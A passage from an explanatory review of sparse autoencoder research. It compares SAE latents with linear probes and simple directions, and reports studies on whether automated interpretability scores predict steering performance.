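- Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations, including when data were scarce, labels contained errors, or test texts differed from training texts.
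- Wu and colleagues, who built AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, found SAEs inferior to prompting. They also did worse than a simple direction, the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it.
- A Google DeepMind team reported similar results on a probing task relevant to safety, and announced in the report's title that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

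In a 2024 study summarised by Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and collaborators tested SAEs on chess-playing models, where the right answers are known. They scored how well single latents identified properties of the board, such as which piece stands on a square. The best SAEs scored 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes trained on the same activations and 0.11 for SAEs trained on a chess model with random weights. The SAEs had therefore learned something real about the board, but they separated out much less information than the activations contained.

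That study also shows that SAEs can score well on a test by capturing superficial patterns. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, SAEs scored 0.52 on reconstructing the position. When the researchers ignored pieces that had not left their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. Shi and colleagues found no equivalent check in the benchmarks for language models.

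Probes and difference directions need labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. SAEs do not, so they can also be used to look for concepts that nobody had thought of, a use these comparisons do not test. The comparisons do show that low reconstruction error is little reason to expect an SAE to beat a simpler method on a labelled task.

### Interpretability scores and steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretability, a possible alternative to reconstruction error, predicts how useful an SAE is for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, in five designs and at six levels of sparsity, on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's automated interpretability score and usefulness for steering with AxBench's steering score.

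To steer a model with a latent, they add the latent's decoder direction to the activation while the model writes:

$$x_{steer} = x + \alpha\, m\, d$$

Here $d$ is the decoder direction, $m$ sets the scale (for example, the latent's highest value) and $\alpha$ is an adjustable strength. A language model then gives the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so text rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

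Across all pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50. It was not statistically significant at any higher L0 level, and the estimates were slightly negative above an L0 of 500.

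Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents have little effect on a model's output and were obscuring the relationship between interpretability and steering. They therefore selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed how strongly the model favoured its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero among the selected latents.

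Chanin's shuffled decoder suggests one reason why automated interpretability scores are only weakly linked to steering performance. Shuffling gave every latent the wrong decoder direction but left the interpretability score unchanged, because that score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. Steering adds the decoder direction to the model's activations, so a latent with an accurate description can still steer the model towards something else.
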